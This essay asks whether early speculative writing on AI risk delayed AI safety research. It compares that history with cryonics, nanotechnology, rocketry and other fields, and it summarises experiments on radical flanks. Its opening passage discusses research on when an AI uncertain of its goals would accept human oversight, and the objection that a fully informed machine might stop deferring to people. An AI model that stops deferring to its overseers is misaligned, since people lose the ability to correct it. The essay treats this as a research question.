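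With the economist's case at an impasse, Hadfield-Menell turned to his own. His 2016 paper with Russell and others, "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", describes a game in which a person and a robot both try to satisfy the person's preferences. Only the person knows these preferences, so the robot has to learn them, for example by watching the person. A related paper identified conditions under which a robot that is uncertain about its goal would prefer human oversight. Hadfield-Menell said he had always meant the framework as a precise language for analysing alignment proposals. For ten years, he said, people from LessWrong had come up to him at his laboratory and at conferences to persuade him that it did not solve alignment, though he had never claimed that it did. Their usual objection was that a machine with nothing left to learn about our preferences would have no reason to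 defer to us. He agreed, but found that few of them believed him when he said so.

Habryka replied that LessWrong had hardly dismissed the work. The site had more than 100 posts and 500 comments about it, and he had spent over 50 hours on it. If anything, he thought it had taken up too much of talented people's time. In his view, critics were mostly answering Russell, who was much better known and spoke as if the approach solved large parts of the problem. Hadfield-Menell had never posted on LessWrong to correct them. He answered that he had stayed away because he expected a hostile reception, and that people who argue with an author about a paper should go by what the paper claims.

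Lawrence Chan, who had been a doctoral student in the same research centre at Berkeley, partly agreed with each of them. He thought LessWrong users had discussed the work a lot but not very charitably, and he guessed that the typical commenter had not read the paper. But he also recalled academic reviewers mistaking the framework for an algorithm, which weakens Hadfield-Menell's claim that researchers with the right training understood it easily. Habryka eventually conceded, in a message to Hadfield-Menell, that Hadfield-Menell's purpose for the framework had received little attention and that many people had probably made some kind of mistake. Hadfield-Menell declined to read the message because it began by disputing his account of academic norms, and Habryka responded with an insult.

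Both men relied on evidence that leaves people out. Hadfield-Menell expected that at least four in five trained researchers who tried to engage with LessWrong had an experience like his. But people with a grievance are more likely than people who had a pleasant time to confide in a known critic, and the few who backed him up during the quarrel had chosen to reply. Habryka's 500 comments all come from people who took part, so his count omits any researcher who read the site for ten minutes and left without commenting.

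The dispute is also mainly about how members of a community behaved on a website and at conferences from about 2016 on, so it can't establish that essays from 2000 to 2014 delayed "Concrete Problems". Hadfield-Menell kept away from LessWrong but went on working on alignment, so he isn't an example of a researcher who was deterred. He was grateful that he had reached the ideas through Russell and that he was already a mature researcher when he started dealing with the LessWrong community.

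One of his remarks does bear on 2016. He said the wider machine learning community had also engaged only shallowly with his work, because his paper "dared to cite Bostrom" and took the ideas of Yudkowsky and Omohundro seriously. If he is right, a technical paper lost some readers because of its association with the early writers, in the same year that Amodei and his co-authors were keeping their distance from those writers. But he was looking back over ten years and did not name anyone who had objected to the citation. His paper may also have received less attention than he hoped for other reasons, as many good papers do.

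## What happened in other fields that began with speculation

Nobody can know how AI safety would have developed without Yudkowsky and Bostrom. But other fields also began with bold claims about things that did not yet exist, and some of them grew while others stalled. Luke Muehlhauser, who had tried for years as MIRI's director to interest AI researchers in safety, looked for histories of such fields after he left for Open Philanthropy.

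### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) identifies cryonics and molecular nanotechnology as two fields that grew especially slowly. Cryonics is the practice of storing people at very low temperatures when medicine can no longer sustain them, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. It began in the 1960s, but companies had preserved only about 250 people by 2017. Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny "assemblers" that would bond atoms together precisely enough to build almost anything the laws of nature allow. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* made the idea famous, but it attracted little funding or scientific attention.

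Muehlhauser noticed a similar sequence in both histories. Advocates wrote for the public before doing much technical work. The press coverage annoyed cryobiologists and chemists, who felt that work without real evidence was getting more attention than their own research. Some also wrongly suspected that it was well funded. The advocates spoke dismissively of these scientists, who were their most natural recruits, and the scientists responded with boundary work. Yudkowsky's writing on alchemy and doctorates was similarly dismissive.

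Cryobiologists went furthest. According to Muehlhauser, they called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. Their professional societies denied promotion to members with ties to cryonics or asked them to resign, and changed the bylaws to keep new ones out. Cryobiologists also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own. They wrote to California's board of funeral directors and embalmers, urging it to investigate the cryonicists and shut them down. Muehlhauser relied on an account by the cryonicist Mike Darwin for all of this, and warned that Darwin might be biased.

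Organised hostility may have stunted cryonics, but machine learning researchers were much less hostile to the writers on AI risk. Some of them laughed at Bostrom's expense in Phoenix, though the organisers of a major conference had invited him to speak there.

Muehlhauser wrote that doubts about whether the ideas could work at all might entirely explain the slow growth, and that he was very uncertain whether anything else had made a difference. Nobody has revived a frozen person or built an assembler, and a more tactful movement with the same problem might have grown just as slowly. An essay in The New Atlantis called on the US government to reinstate a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. Until that question is answered, nobody can say how much the chemists' hostility slowed the field.

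Drexler also fits the pattern less well than the cryonicists do. He published a technical paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981, five years before his popular book, but it did not protect him.

### Nanotechnology without Drexler

Muehlhauser wrote that the National Nanotechnology Initiative largely excluded Drexler in favour of more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. He also wrote that President George W. Bush created the initiative in 2003. Its website gives that year as its official creation because Bush signed an act of Congress then, but President Clinton had already sought funding for it. In a press release of 21 January 2000, *President Clinton's Budget Makes Investments in National Nanotechnology Initiative*, the White House announced a request for $497 million for the following financial year, 84% more than the year before. The Congressional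 Research Service, in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015), put total spending from 2001 to 2015 at about $20.9 billion.

The three-year difference changes the order of events. Congress was already paying for the programme when Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, published his objections to assemblers in September 2001, and by then scientists had a large budget to protect. Muehlhauser's date would leave open the possibility that chemists discredited Drexler and the government then set up a programme without him.

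Smalley had once admired Drexler. He read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later called it the "trigger event" for his own work in nanotechnology. He said so in an exchange of letters with Drexler, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Smalley had argued that an assembler's fingers would be too fat and too sticky to control every atom in a reaction. Drexler replied that his machines would have no such fingers and would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, as enzymes do. Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water and can't make steel or silicon. When Drexler said his factories would not contain enzymes either, Smalley objected that pushing molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction.

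In his last letter, Smalley told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently spoken to about 700 school students near Houston, and nearly half of the essays he read beforehand assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible. Money and reputation were at stake as well as chemistry. Baum reported that Smalley also thought talk of nanobots threatened public support for nanotechnology, while Drexler believed that the initiative's leaders had dismissed his ideas to keep the public calm.

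The magazine also played a part in the quarrel. *Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) argues that both men used the magazine for boundary work, while its staff used the two men to reduce a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposed views. Newspapers that ran pictures of the Terminator next to articles on Bostrom may have had a similar effect.

Nanotechnology's advocates were willing to speculate themselves. *Will Small be Beautiful?*, a history of how they marketed the initiative, describes their optimistic visions of how nanotechnology would improve society. The White House promised "the next industrial revolution" while admitting that many of the goals might take 20 years or more. Officials and scientists were apparently much more comfortable with speculation about distant benefits than about distant dangers. If AI researchers felt the same way, even a more polite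 warning about AI would have met some resistance.

### Did the speculation start nanotechnology?

The anthropologist Chris Toumey asked almost the same question about nanotechnology that people now ask about AI safety. Many accounts trace nanotechnology to a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", and Drexler presented himself as Feynman's heir. For *Apostolic Succession* (2005), Toumey chose three breakthroughs: the scanning tunnelling microscope, the atomic force microscope and the first manipulation of individual atoms. He then counted citations and wrote to the scientists responsible for the breakthroughs.

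Toumey found three citations of Feynman's talk from the 1960s and four from the 1970s. The four scientists who replied all said the talk had not influenced their work. Heinrich Rohrer, who shared a Nobel Prize for the tunnelling microscope, said he and his colleague had not heard of it until their invention was widely known. Don Eigler, who spelled out "IBM" in xenon atoms, had read the talk years earlier and looked it up again within weeks of first moving an atom, but said it had no effect on the technical side of his work. Rohrer and Eigler denied at least as firmly that Drexler had influenced them.

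Toumey concluded that nanotechnology had begun independently of Feynman's talk, and that scientists took an interest in the talk afterwards, perhaps because a new science needed a founder with authority. This is strong evidence for the independence claim in nanotechnology's case, because scientists had no motive to deny a debt to Feynman, whom nearly everyone admired. They did have a motive to deny one to Drexler, who was unpopular.

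Drexler's speculation did help recruit one pioneer of protein design, Carl Pabo, who called Drexler "a key source of my motivation" and followed his suggestions in detail in a 1983 article. William DeGrado, another leading protein designer, came across Drexler's paper only after he had started.

Stan Williams of Hewlett-Packard told Toumey that he had spent a huge amount of energy over some 15 years distancing himself from Drexler, whose claims were the biggest obstacle he faced when presenting his work in public. He named his laboratory's group "Quantum Science Research" to avoid the word "nanotechnology". Nobody from machine learning has made such a plain statement about Yudkowsky or Bostrom, although "Concrete Problems" is worded with similar care. But Williams stayed in the field and led a successful group. Toumey wrote only to prominent scientists, so he could not have heard from anyone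 whom Drexler's reputation had kept out.

The inventors' answers do not fully apply to AI safety. Rohrer had never heard of Feynman's talk when he built his microscope, whereas at least three of the people who wrote "Concrete Problems" had dealt with MIRI beforehand. A microscope is also useful to people with no interest in assemblers. Research on distributional shift is likewise useful to people with no interest in AI risk, but research on how to supervise a machine that understands the world better than its supervisor is less so.

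### Fields that overcame a bad start

Drexler compared his calculations to studies of spaceflight before Sputnik. Spaceflight did begin with speculation, some of it by eccentrics. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published an equation for how much speed a rocket can gain by burning its fuel:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

The American physicist Robert Goddard suggested in 1919 that a rocket could reach the Moon. *The New York Times* mocked him, wrongly claiming that a rocket needs air to push against. In the 1940s, engineers at Caltech called their rocket centre the Jet Propulsion Laboratory partly because "rocket" still sounded disreputable, much as Williams later avoided "nanotechnology". The embarrassment about rocketry faded once large rockets flew.

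Rocket enthusiasts had advantages that cryonicists lacked. Anyone with some mathematics could check Tsiolkovsky's equation, and Goddard could test a small rocket on his aunt's farm in 1926. Armies also wanted rockets, regardless of any interest in space travel. Cryonicists have to wait for future medicine to learn whether their methods worked. The early writing on AI risk was closer to cryonics, because there was no small version of a superintelligent machine to experiment on. "Concrete Problems" offered a small test comparable to Goddard's rocket, in which a simulated robot might knock over a vase.

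The comparison is limited because Tsiolkovsky and Goddard wanted people to build rockets, and working rockets proved them right, while Yudkowsky and Bostrom warned about machines that other people were building. Powerful AI made their subject more urgent but did not by itself prove that a catastrophe would follow.

Muehlhauser also described fields that grew despite irritating people in related fields. In the United States, theologians and philosophers took over medical ethics from doctors, many of whom resented it. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% required one. Courts and government commissions had wanted experts on the subject, and doctors had neglected it.

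Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal rules, is an even better counterexample. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, recalled that people like Richard Posner would study family law for six weeks and then write articles explaining that everyone in the field was completely wrong. The specialists would reply that they had been only 80% wrong. Posner was as dismissive as Yudkowsky ever was, but legal scholars could check his arguments and use them in their own articles. Rudeness seems to do less damage when its targets can quickly see that the critic has a point, which few machine learning researchers could in 2008.

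### Radical flanks

Williams's complaint about Drexler raises the question of whether an extreme wing helps or harms the moderates, which sociologists have studied in protest movements. Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, uses that term for the effects, helpful or harmful, that a movement's radicals have on the reputation and success of its moderates. He counts a group as radical if outsiders consider its aims, language or tactics illegitimate. Historical evidence alone rarely shows which effect is stronger, because radicals may turn to extreme methods when moderates are already winning.

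*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments. In one, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group. The descriptions varied in the group's goal (better conditions on farms, or an end to all use of animals) and its tactics (peaceful marches, or blocking traffic and throwing blood over meat trucks). Everyone then read the same description of a different, moderate group and rated their support for it. The other experiment did the same with climate groups and 1,656 people. The table gives average support for the moderate group.

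| What people had read about the other group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates by about a quarter of a point on the 7-point scale and by about four points out of 100. The moderates looked less extreme by comparison, and people identified with them more. Radical aims made no reliable difference to support. The tactics also hurt the radicals themselves, and the Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six other experiments in which extreme protest made people identify less with the cause.

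The speculative writers had radical ideas but used ordinary tactics, such as essays and talks. The third row of the table is therefore closest to their case, and its small advantage over the first row could easily be chance. On this evidence, "Concrete Problems" gained little from looking moderate beside *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky's insults might count as radical language, which the experiments did not test.

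Simpson and colleagues admitted that their design favoured the moderates, because people read about both groups within minutes of each other and could easily contrast them. With a longer gap, people might have lumped the groups together. They also suspected that moderates who openly disown the radicals would gain more, and that opponents who link the two could cancel the gain. Amodei and his co-authors had disowned the extreme scenarios in print, while critics in the press and on social media often treated all worries about AI as the same.

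Even a solid result about the public probably wouldn't apply to scientists choosing a research topic. Survey respondents can say they support a climate group without doing anything for it, but a researcher who takes up AI safety gives it years of work and becomes one of the moderates, whom colleagues may confuse with the radicals. A slight rise in average goodwill may also recruit nobody. AI Impacts' 2016 survey found considerable support for safety research at a time when few people were doing it. The field needed a few dozen committed people, and they may have reacted quite differently from the average.

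In the climate experiment, people who read about radical tactics also expected others to approve more of the moderate group. This effect may matter more among scientists than in a survey, because scientists depend on what colleagues think of their work when they apply for jobs and grants. But in Williams's case, at least, the radical neighbour seems to have made approval harder to get.

### How far the comparison goes

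Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because good sources existed and partly because the fields resembled AI safety as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016. If hostility from neighbouring fields was part of that resemblance, we would expect his cases to show it. He also spent less time on cryonics and nanotechnology than on bioethics, and said his impressions of those two fields were more likely to be wrong.

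Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology both had early publicity, insults, boundary work and an unproven central idea, so comparing them can't show which of these problems held both fields back. A useful test would be a field with a sound idea and rude advocates, or the reverse. Law and economics roughly fits the first description, and it flourished. That suggests that the quality of the idea matters more than the manners of its advocates, but it is only one case, and Posner, one of its advocates, was arguing with fellow lawyers.

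AI safety differs from the stunted fields mainly in that the technology it concerned advanced soon after the early writing. Nobody had built an assembler decades after *Engines of Creation*, whereas AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol within two years of *Superintelligence*. Cryobiologists might well have forgiven the cryonicists if surgeons had revived a frozen dog in 1980. The early writers on AI risk may have made the same mistakes as the cryonicists and been lucky that engineers elsewhere made their subject hard to ignore. Cryonics may be a better guide than spaceflight to the harm the writing did in the years before deep learning took off, when readers could judge the subject only by its advocates.
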